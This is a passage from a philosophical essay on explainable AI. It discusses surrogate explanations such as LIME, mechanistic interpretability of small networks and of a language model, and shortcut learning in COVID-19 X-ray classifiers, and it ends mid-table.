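These are good reasons for the bank to want more than a record of accuracy, but weaker reasons against studying inputs and outputs systematically. An auditor could discover the fault by testing applicants with large debts and large savings, or by using a surrogate that covered such applicants. Neither method would show the auditor the mechanism. Páez's contrast between surrogates and functional methods is therefore mostly between broad and narrow knowledge of what the model does.

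### Are true explanations impossible?

Páez also prefers surrogates because he thinks nobody can give a true explanation of why an opaque model made a particular decision. His reasons are that developers use randomness when they select data and train a model, and that the finished model may contain millions of values that depend on one another. If he is wrong, a partly false surrogate looks like a second-best option.

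The first reason fails for most models that classify loan applications. Randomness in training affects which model the developers end up with, but once they have fixed its weights, it normally does the same arithmetic every time it receives the same application. Suppose the bank had drawn the number 30 in the toy formula out of a hat. Nobody could explain why the number was 30 and not 25, but the model would still have refused Ana because she scored 10 and needed 20. Some models, such as chatbots that choose among several likely words, also use random numbers when they run, but this is separate from the randomness in training.

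Complexity is a more serious obstacle. Although a complete record of the model's calculations would be a true account of how it reached its decision, it would be too long for anyone to follow. Complexity therefore makes it hard to find an explanation that is both true and short enough to grasp, but it doesn't show that no true explanation exists. Researchers have also recovered the actual method of a small neural network from its weights, so Páez is too pessimistic when he says that true explanations are impossible "in principle".

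People can also learn narrower facts about an opaque model. For example, the toy model would have approved Ana if her income had been 60. This is exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the model. Páez would call this a counterfactual statement, not an explanation. He points out that XAI researchers often confuse such statements with contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation of why the model refused Ana *rather than* approving her has to cite facts about what happened. The distinction is sound, but his own test of understanding requires true counterfactuals.

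A more modest version of his case for surrogates still holds. When the model is large and the user is not a programmer, it may be impossible in practice to give a true explanation that the user can follow, and a simplified one may be the best anyone can offer.

### Surrogates as idealisations

Critics of post-hoc methods think that a simplified explanation of this sort is worse than it looks. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because the user wrongly believes that she understands the model. Fleisher reconstructs their objection as follows:

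1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the opaque model.
2. Its outputs do not always match those of the opaque model.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide much understanding.
4. Surrogates therefore do not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a surrogate matched the opaque model perfectly, the bank could use the surrogate instead. He rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both defects too, yet students understand gases better after learning it.

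His main example is LIME, a widely used local method. To explain Ana's refusal, LIME would

- create many altered copies of her application;
- run the opaque model on each copy;
- fit a linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies most like the original;
- report how much each feature counts in that equation.

For small changes to Ana's figures, the equation would be

score = income − 2 × debt.

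Savings do not appear in the equation. Fleisher thinks simplifications like this can help people in three ways. The equation is easy to follow. Giving savings no weight marks them as unimportant. The equation also directs attention to a pattern that matters to the user, even if it leaves out other things that make a difference.

Fleisher illustrates this last benefit with vampire bats, which feed one another after an unsuccessful hunt. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain how this habit could have evolved. Limited numbers and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but biologists leave them out to see more clearly how each bat gains in the long run by sharing.

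LIME can also expose a bad model. The paper that introduced LIME describes a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background, which happened to appear in the pictures of wolves. Developers thus learned something true and important about the model from a local explanation that was false in many details.

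Fleisher recognises that a feature with no weight in LIME's equation might change the decision if it changed enough. He replies that applicants are more likely to make small changes, so it is more useful to tell them about those. Ana's case supports him. Since her savings add nothing to her score and each unit of debt lowers it by two points, she can use 5 of her savings to pay off 5 of her debt. Her score rises to 20 and the model approves her. She can work this out from LIME's equation, although the equation is wrong about larger savings.

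The same simplification would mislead Ben, who has an income of 10, no debt and savings of 10. He also scores 10. According to LIME's equation, he can get the loan only by doubling his income. But if he is retired and about to sell a boat for 30, he will soon have savings of 40, and the model will approve him. Whether leaving out savings is harmless depends on what the applicant can change.

### When a simplification deceives

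Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, offers a way to tell useful simplifications from deceptive ones. She compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to motorways, and the institute later removed the simplification.

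The ideal gas law and the Dutch model both contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone doesn't explain what was wrong with the Dutch model. Sullivan borrows Strevens's rule that a model may distort only factors that make no difference to the result. The ideal gas law satisfies this rule when the gas is thin. The Dutch model broke it by distorting the distance that nitrogen travels from roads, which makes a large difference to how much of the pollution roads cause.

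Sullivan recommends that researchers also ask what a simplification is for, which values guide it, how they measure success and how they present the result to users. She finds that leading feature-ranking methods often fail by this standard, as do methods that suggest counterfactual changes. She cites a test in which the best feature-ranking method matched the opaque model in only about 85 per cent of cases, and LIME often did worse. A bank that relied on such a method could be wrong about roughly one applicant in seven, though Sullivan would add that the percentage alone does not show whether the errors matter.

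By her test, a report that gives Ben's savings no weight is deceptive if its purpose is to advise him, because savings make a difference to whether he can get a loan. The bank could fix this by replacing the false claim that savings are irrelevant with the true claim that an increase of less than 30 would not have changed the decision. The new wording is nearly as short and tells Ben where the explanation stops applying.

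The test is stricter than Fleisher's view, which accepts the model of the bats even though it distorts factors that make a difference. Sullivan says that Strevens's rule describes only one kind of idealisation and others may suit XAI better. Fleisher could therefore accept her criticism of the advice to Ben and still hold that LIME's equation is a good idealisation for Ana.

*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can come from the limits of a method or from users' own biases. A bank would deceive Ben intentionally if it knew about the rule on savings and hid it from him, but it would mislead him just as badly without meaning to if its software tried only small changes.

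### Toy surrogates and their rivals

In his 2024 paper, Páez defends surrogates differently, now concentrating on *toy surrogate models*, which are global surrogates simple enough for people without technical training to understand. He prefers them to local methods partly because local explanations are fragile. A tiny change to an input, or a second run of the same method, can produce a different explanation of the same decision.

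Páez denies that toy surrogates are either of the two main kinds of idealisation. Scientists use *Galilean* idealisations to make a problem manageable and hope to remove them later. But if developers removed every simplification from a surrogate, they would be left with the opaque model. *Aristotelian* idealisations, which include Strevens's, keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez thinks surrogates cannot do this, because developers can often find several that are equally accurate but rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect.

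Two surrogates for the toy loan model show the effect. Rule A approves an applicant if income − 2 × debt is at least 20. Rule B also approves anyone with savings of at least 40.

| Income, debt, savings | Score | Toy model | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 10 | 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 80, 20, 10 | 40 | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| 50, 20, 40 | 20 | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
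| 40, 20, 40 | 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |

Each rule matches the model in three out of four cases, but the rules differ on whether savings matter. Páez concludes that we have no known truth to judge surrogates against, so we should judge them by how well they help people use the opaque model.

This conclusion is premature, because the opaque model's own decisions are facts and the developers can obtain more of them at any time. The third row shows that Rule A should include savings, and the fourth shows that Rule B credits them too soon. The Rashomon effect shows that the evidence so far may not favour one surrogate, but more tests could. Páez's claim that two surrogates may suit different people is more plausible. For example, Rule A is enough for Ana, but Ben needs to know about savings.

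On his account, a person has objectual understanding of an opaque model if she understands how it turns inputs into outputs, including which inputs matter most, and can connect these inputs and outputs to things she recognises in the world. The second condition is a useful addition to his earlier argument, because applicants need to know about more than the model. Suppose Ana hears that savings of 40 would win her the loan, so she borrows the extra 30. Her debt rises to 50, the first part of her score falls to 0, and the model rejects her again with a score of 10. Karimi and colleagues similarly criticise methods that only look for the smallest change in the inputs. Such methods ignore how one figure affects another in real life, so their advice may be impossible to follow or may not work.

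One of Páez's examples of a toy surrogate is a decision tree for diabetes, which Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque model that sorts patients into high and low risk. A patient can see from the tree that lowering her cholesterol and using less tobacco would together make a large difference to her classification. She can also see how her age, which she can't change, combines with the factors she can.

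Another of his examples is harder to classify as a surrogate. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only a defendant's age and any previous failures to appear in court, but performed as well as an opaque model that used 64 features. As Páez describes it, they derived the checklist from the court cases, not from the opaque model's decisions. So it could be just as accurate overall and still disagree with the opaque model about many individual defendants. A defendant who studied the checklist would not learn why the opaque model had kept him in jail.

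The checklist is better evidence for Cynthia Rudin's argument that institutions should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can follow, rather than opaque ones. If a model with two features does as well as one with 64, a court does not need the opaque model or a surrogate for it. Fleisher agrees that a simple model is the better choice where it is equally accurate. But the case for surrogates is strongest in tasks such as recognising images and translating, where many developers think that opaque models do much better.

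### What people can do with explanations

If understanding a model means being able to answer what-if questions about it, researchers should test whether explanations help people answer them. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 included a study of users. Bastani and colleagues tested their diabetes tree by asking people to work out what it implied for altered cases and to identify groups of patients at high risk. People answered more of the questions about risky groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. This is close to the right kind of test, but it shows only that people could use the surrogate. The tree did not always match the opaque model, so some answers that were correct about the tree may have been wrong about the model.

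More recent research often measures whether explanations improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations were not effective. The paper attributes the difference to how much the explanations added to what people could already do. In the second experiment, it estimates this added value at about zero, except for one type of explanation on one set of book reviews.

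This finding is useful to designers of such systems, but it does not show how well participants understood them. A person who sees certain words highlighted in a review may learn to recognise fake reviews but still be unable to predict how the system will classify the next one. Someone else might predict the system's output perfectly but make no better decisions, because she was already as good at the task as the system.

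*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also concerns fake reviews, describes a conflict between accuracy and usefulness. Explanations that closely follow a model's internal workings may seem opaque or arbitrary to users. Users report that explanations in a more human style are useful and persuasive, but these may have little to do with what the model did. Páez had the same worry about explanations that developers tailor to users' expectations. Because an explanation can seem helpful without being accurate, researchers can't measure understanding by asking people whether it was helpful.

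In a 2025 paper, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues report a user study of this danger. They argue that people tend to trust explanations too much and rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent, so even an explanation that follows the field's best practice can deceive them. Keil's finding about helicopters and bicycles makes this plausible. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld mention evidence that such overconfidence grows when people think more abstractly, perhaps because they mistake knowing a device's purpose for knowing how it works.

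A better test would ask people to predict the model's decisions in new cases, including some very different from the one explained to them. Someone who had read LIME's report on Ana could correctly predict the effect of a slightly higher income or a slightly smaller debt, so they would get full marks on a test that included only small changes. But they would give the wrong answer for savings of 40.

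## A small neural network whose method was recovered from its weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs from the numbers inside it, instead of building a simpler model to imitate it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with functional interpretation, which treats the step from input to output as a whole. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the best-known successes of the mechanistic approach, recovering the method a network uses to add numbers modulo 113 from the network's weights. This result counts against Páez's claim that true explanations of opaque models are unavailable.

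Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them as usual and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, and one layer of 512 neurons.

The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the pairs it was trained on right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

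### Adding numbers by combining waves

The recovered method has four steps. A smaller case, 3 + 4 modulo 5, shows how they work. Here p is the modulus, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is a whole number that sets the frequency of a wave.

1. The network turns a into two numbers, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same with b. These are the coordinates of points on a circle. With p = 5 and k = 1, the number 3 lies 216° round the circle, at (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 lies 288° round it, at (0.31, −0.95).
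2. The middle layers combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles. Its first coordinate is cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, where A and B are the two angles, and a similar formula gives the second. In the example, 216° + 288° = 504°, which is the same position as 144°.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). This is largest when c is the correct answer.
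4. The network repeats this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 4 modulo 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The correct answer, 2, has the highest score by a wide margin. But with 113 possible answers, a single wave would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the next two 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one wave scores much lower on others. If all five waves count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

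*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the method conceptually amounts to representing numbers as rotations and combining the rotations. Someone who can read a clock can therefore follow it without trigonometry, and can see at once that adding 113 to either number would not change the result. This makes the account intelligible by de Regt and Dieks's second criterion.

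### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Nanda and colleagues first found the waves in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent where the numbers enter the network, and later layers made significant use of five. Scores of the form cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) at those five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

A good fit might be a by-product of another method, so the researchers also changed the network and measured its loss, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

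| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas for waves of one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions in the neuron layer that carry the five waves | 5.27 |

There are ten directions because each of the five waves needs two, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Without these directions, the network did worse than if it had treated all the answers as equally likely. When the researchers instead removed everything except the key frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is strong evidence that the network relied almost entirely on the five waves.

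### Questions that a full table of answers leaves open

As with the loan model, someone with a full table of the network's outputs could answer what-if questions about the inputs but not about the mechanism. The table would have 12,769 rows and would be identical for any other network that had learned the task perfectly.

Someone who knows the recovered method can answer what-if questions about the network. She can say that removing the wave with k = 14 would do damage and that removing the one with k = 15 would not. She can also explain why a network with only one wave would make mistakes.

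Knowing the network's method also helps answer questions about its training. Nanda and colleagues tested versions of the network saved during training, once with only the key frequencies and once without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network made no visible progress on new sums. But over the same period, removing the key frequencies made its results on the training sums steadily worse, so it was already coming to depend on them. Its results on new sums jumped later, as a training rule that penalises large weights removed what was left of the memorised answers. Someone who tested the network only on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it was still just memorising. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen.

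People can learn more from probing if they record the network's score for every possible answer as well as its final choice. The waves are visible in these scores, which provided some of the evidence for the method. But the scores alone would not show which neurons produce the waves, or what would happen if someone removed them.

### Clocks and pizzas

The explanation of the method's second step, in which the network combines the two points, is the least well established. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues treated the neuron layer as a black box, without explaining how it computes its part.

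Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks could take this step differently. They trained networks to add modulo 59. The method described above, which they called the Clock, requires the network to multiply its inputs, and attention can help it do this. In one network, they fixed the attention so that it could not respond to the inputs. This network seemed to take the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which lies inside the circle like a topping on a pizza.

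The direction of the halfway point from the centre identifies the sum, but the point's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are directly opposite each other on the circle, the halfway point is at the centre and has no direction. The Pizza score is therefore the Clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. The table shows the effect on three sums that all equal 2 modulo 5.

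| Sum | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, because numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another.

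Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead to different methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and studied all the neurons of each frequency together. In both networks, over 99 per cent of the variation in these neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc, as the Pizza method predicts, and the neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

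It builds on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which argues that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each wave narrows down the answer, and together the waves identify it.

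Both sides of the dispute accept much of the 2023 account, including that the networks turn numbers into waves at a few frequencies and favour the answer at which the waves line up. They disagree about the middle step, and so about some what-if questions, such as whether moving the two inputs further apart would weaken the network's score for the correct answer. A person who learned only the Clock account could correctly predict the effect of removing a frequency but be wrong about the effect of moving the inputs apart. Her understanding of the network would be real but incomplete, like that of the engineer whose formula explained the bridge collapse but not the effect of a speed limit.

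Researchers can also miss a method because they describe a network in the wrong terms. Networks that *multiply* modulo a prime seemed to use a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an effect of the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. Using waves suited to multiplication, the paper finds a simple method that turns multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 5, the number 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². Adding the exponents gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, just as 3 × 4 = 12 does.

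### Thousands of explanations for one network

Several accounts of one network may also pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could search it exhaustively.

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out a task. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of simple logical steps, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. One reading might be "either input, but not both" and another "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

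They also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that behaved accordingly. When they changed the activity of neurons there, the output changed exactly as the procedure implied. Both procedures passed this test, and there were 159 ways to match one or the other to the network.

Larger networks had even more explanations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. They stress that these were toy networks on toy tasks, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

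The 85 circuits are less troubling than they may seem, because the test shows only that each circuit can compute XOR alone, not that the network needs it. If two separate circuits can each compute XOR, someone who knows this understands the network better than someone who knows about only one of them. Nanda and colleagues showed both that the key frequencies were enough and that their network failed without them, so an account of that network that left out the waves would omit something it needs.

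The rival logical procedures are harder to dismiss, because they passed tests in which the researchers changed the network from within. Méloux and colleagues suggest either demanding more of an explanation, for instance that it account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out, or accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. De Regt could accept the second response, since he does not require understanding to be true. On a strictly factive view, at most one of two researchers with incompatible accounts of what the network does understands how it works. But either could truly say that the network behaves *as if* it followed her procedure, at least in the tests so far.

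### Tracing the steps of a language model

Language models are much larger than these networks and do many tasks. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024.

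A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the neuron layers, made of up to 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of the active features and their effects on one another, remove the less important features and group similar ones by hand. The graph describes the replacement rather than the original model, so they suppress or activate the same features in the original to check that it responds as the graph predicts.

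In one example, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

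The model's arithmetic contrasts with the small network's. When the model added 36 and 59, some features favoured answers in roughly the right range, while others responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favoured answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues describe these as several rules of thumb working together, not a single coherent procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of a Clock-like method in how language models represent numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the two descriptions are compatible.

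The researchers are frank about how much they could not explain:

- Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
- In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word or word fragment matched the original's on 50 per cent of a set of test prompts. The set included only prompts that the original got right without being very confident.
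- The effects of a change in the replacement were fairly similar to those in the original one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

The first figure is an informal estimate of how often the method was useful. The share of the model's behaviour that people understand is certainly much smaller. Anthropic reported that the method took a few hours and captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts.

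The largest gap is that the 2025 graphs take as given which parts of a prompt the model's attention layers attend to, without explaining why. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it was attending to option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as the correct year. The graphs also contain "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to capture. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with jumbled capitals and misspellings, these nodes made up almost the whole graph for that part of the prompt, so the researchers could not trace why the model had refused. By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the model's output depends on their having been suppressed.

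Researchers have since reduced some of these gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) to one that generates images. But both extensions still hold attention fixed for each prompt, and in the vision-language work, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

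### From circuits to the whole model

Researchers with an accurate graph for each of 10,000 prompts would be in much the same position as Rosa, who had memorised a separate route for every pair of stations. Each graph would explain one output, but a new prompt might direct the model's attention elsewhere, and the researchers would then have to trace that prompt from the beginning.

To get something more like Mark's map, Ameisen and colleagues also studied connections between features that stay the same from one prompt to the next. This worked well for arithmetic. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers ending in 5. But they found most of these connections "rather difficult to understand", partly because features also affect one another through attention.

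On Khalifa's view, enough explanations of single outputs might add up to understanding the model. But those explanations could leave out how the model's parts combine. Someone might know exactly how each of the small network's five waves works without knowing that the network adds their scores together. She would expect each wave to produce near-ties and frequent mistakes, and could not explain why the network is almost always right. As with the climate, Khalifa could reply that she lacks one more explanation, which in this case can be stated in a single sentence. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model's circuits combine, so Khalifa and his critics should agree that people do not yet understand the whole model.

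Researchers can still understand parts of the model. A researcher who correctly predicts that replacing Texas with California will produce "Sacramento" has grasped how a few of the model's parts depend on one another, which she could not learn from a list of its answers. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places that are not American states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer, and they could not have worked out how much more strongly from the circuit for Dallas.

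## Using an opaque model to understand disease or planetary motion

Researchers who trace the circuits of a language model want to understand the model itself, while other scientists train a network to understand something else, such as a disease or the motion of the planets. A doctor might find out which parts of an X-ray a network relies on to detect an infection, and conclude that these parts show what the infection does to the body. She could be right about what the network relies on but wrong about the disease. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knows little about how a network works could still use it to understand a disease.

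### Networks that relied on the letters on X-rays

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee published *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, a study of deep neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Oh and Jin (2026) describe the study in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. The networks did well on X-rays that were not used in training. DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some of the highlighted parts were not signs of disease, including the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the laterality markers, which are letters that show the left or right side of the body.

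To test whether the networks relied on the markers, the researchers swapped the marker on a positive X-ray with the one on a negative X-ray. This changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were useful clues because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. If, for example, one hospital supplied most of the positive X-rays and had its own style of marker, a network could do well by recognising the hospital. On X-rays from new hospitals, where such clues no longer worked, the networks lost about half their performance.

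The saliency maps were accurate, since the networks did rely on the markers. But the maps highlighted cloudy areas of the lungs in the same way, and didn't distinguish signs of disease from incidental effects of how people had collected the images. To tell these apart, a person has to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for. A printed letter is easy to rule out as a symptom, but judging whether an infection might change the outline of the heart takes more medical knowledge.

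### Opacity or a weak link to the world?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. In her view, opacity is not the main obstacle, even though doctors who could follow every step of the networks would have noticed the markers at once.

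She starts with a model that is not opaque. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, with empty squares as vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays if three are its own kind, but moves if only two are. The board ends up segregated even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

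Schelling's model provides a *how-possibly* explanation because it shows that people's preferences could segregate a city without any institutional racism. A *how-actually* explanation would identify what did segregate a real city. The model could not provide one by itself, however well anyone understood it. Sullivan thinks it began to help explain real segregation only after W. A. V. Clark's studies in the early 1990s found limited evidence that such preferences affect where people live.

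More knowledge of the model's workings would not have had the same effect. People can understand how the preferences lead to segregation without knowing the route of a particular coin or the programming language used to simulate the board. Similarly, a computer can work out 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by several procedures, and a climate scientist who needs the answer does not have to know which one it used. Sullivan accepts that people can understand very little through a complete black box, such as the infallible oracle, where they know only the inputs and outputs. But she argues that deep networks are less opaque, because developers know how they trained them and can use saliency maps to find out roughly which features matter.

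She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier (2017) | Whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | Strong, since doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
| Deep Patient (2016) | Which of 78 medical problems a patient will develop, from medical records | Mixed, since some entries reflect doctors' decisions, not causes of disease |
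| Face classifier (2018) | Whether someone identifies as gay or straight, from dating-site photographs | Very weak, since the network also tracks grooming and conventions for profile pictures |

Deep Patient's developers trained it on the records of over 700,000 people, and it increased predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that having had the test is little help in predicting who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

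The face classifier was also accurate. Given five photographs of each man, it picked out the gay man from a pair 91 per cent of the time, and it scored 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that grooming has nothing to do with prenatal hormones, so the network's success does not help us understand why people differ in orientation.

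Because the three networks are equally opaque, the comparison shows that something besides opacity affects how much people can understand with them, but not that opacity is harmless. To show that, Sullivan would need to compare two networks with equally strong links to the world, one more opaque than the other. The X-ray study suggests that doctors would often do worse with the more opaque one, because DeGrave and colleagues identified what was wrong with the link by examining what the networks relied on. Sullivan can agree, since she thinks saliency maps help people rule out unsuitable models. But if so, finding out how a network works is one way scientists reduce link uncertainty, and the two problems are harder to separate than her argument suggests.

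The melanoma classifier is Sullivan's most favourable example, but it is not obvious how much the network itself adds, since dermatologists already understood a good deal about moles. She considers the worry that the outside evidence might supply all the understanding, and answers that a model can still explain things after scientists have confirmed its link to the world. This is convincing for Schelling's checkerboard, because anyone can follow how the preferences produce segregation. But if the classifier has picked up a new pattern of pigment that indicates cancer, dermatologists learn about the pattern only when someone works out what it is, which makes the classifier less opaque.

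### Possible explanations and objectual understanding

Sullivan thinks Deep Patient already provides how-possibly explanations because it shows how schizophrenia can be predicted from past medical records. Räz and Beisbart set a higher standard for explanation in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2024). Oh and Jin report that, for Räz and Beisbart, how-actually explanations identify the real mechanism, while how-possibly explanations give at most a weaker form of understanding, which Räz and Beisbart treat as objectual. By their definition, objectual understanding typically requires knowing about a domain and grasping connections within it. These connections may be merely logical or probabilistic, and a person can have some objectual understanding without an explanation.

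Suppose a doctor learned from Deep Patient that people who develop schizophrenia often have earlier records of sleep problems. On this view, she would understand the illness slightly better, although she could not explain why anyone develops it. This is less than Grimm requires for grasp, because she could predict who is at risk but could not say whether treating the sleep problems would prevent the illness. She would be much like the eighteenth-century biologists who could predict which animals were warm-blooded but could not say why.

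Schelling's model and Deep Patient are also less alike than the phrase "how-possibly explanation" suggests. Schelling describes a mechanism that may or may not operate in real cities. Deep Patient finds correlations that do exist in medical records, which shows that disease can be predicted from them, but it does not describe how someone could fall ill. Räz and Beisbart's weaker notion of objectual understanding therefore better describes what doctors can gain from Deep Patient.

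### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

One might hope that scientists could get from possible explanations to actual ones by building more accurate networks and describing them more accurately. Oh and Jin argue that this would never be enough:

1. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world.
2. An explanation of the model is faithful if it correctly describes the model.
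3. Neither of these checks compares the model's inner workings with the phenomenon's causes or mechanisms.
4. Someone with a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it could therefore still be wrong about how the phenomenon works.

In their notation, f is the phenomenon, h\* is the model, and g\* = E(h\*) is the explanation that a method E produces from the model alone. Reliability is how well the outputs of h\* match those of f, and faithfulness is how well g\* describes h\*. Even a circuit-level account of a network is only a more detailed g\*. Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases. The first, the laterality markers, is the easiest to detect because the networks did badly at new hospitals.

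A misleading clue is harder to catch when it works wherever researchers can test it. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for an X-ray may be such a clue, because part of this positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. One network might use signs of infection in the lungs, while another uses only the patient's position.

| Patient | Network that reads the lungs | Network that reads the position |
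|---|---|---|
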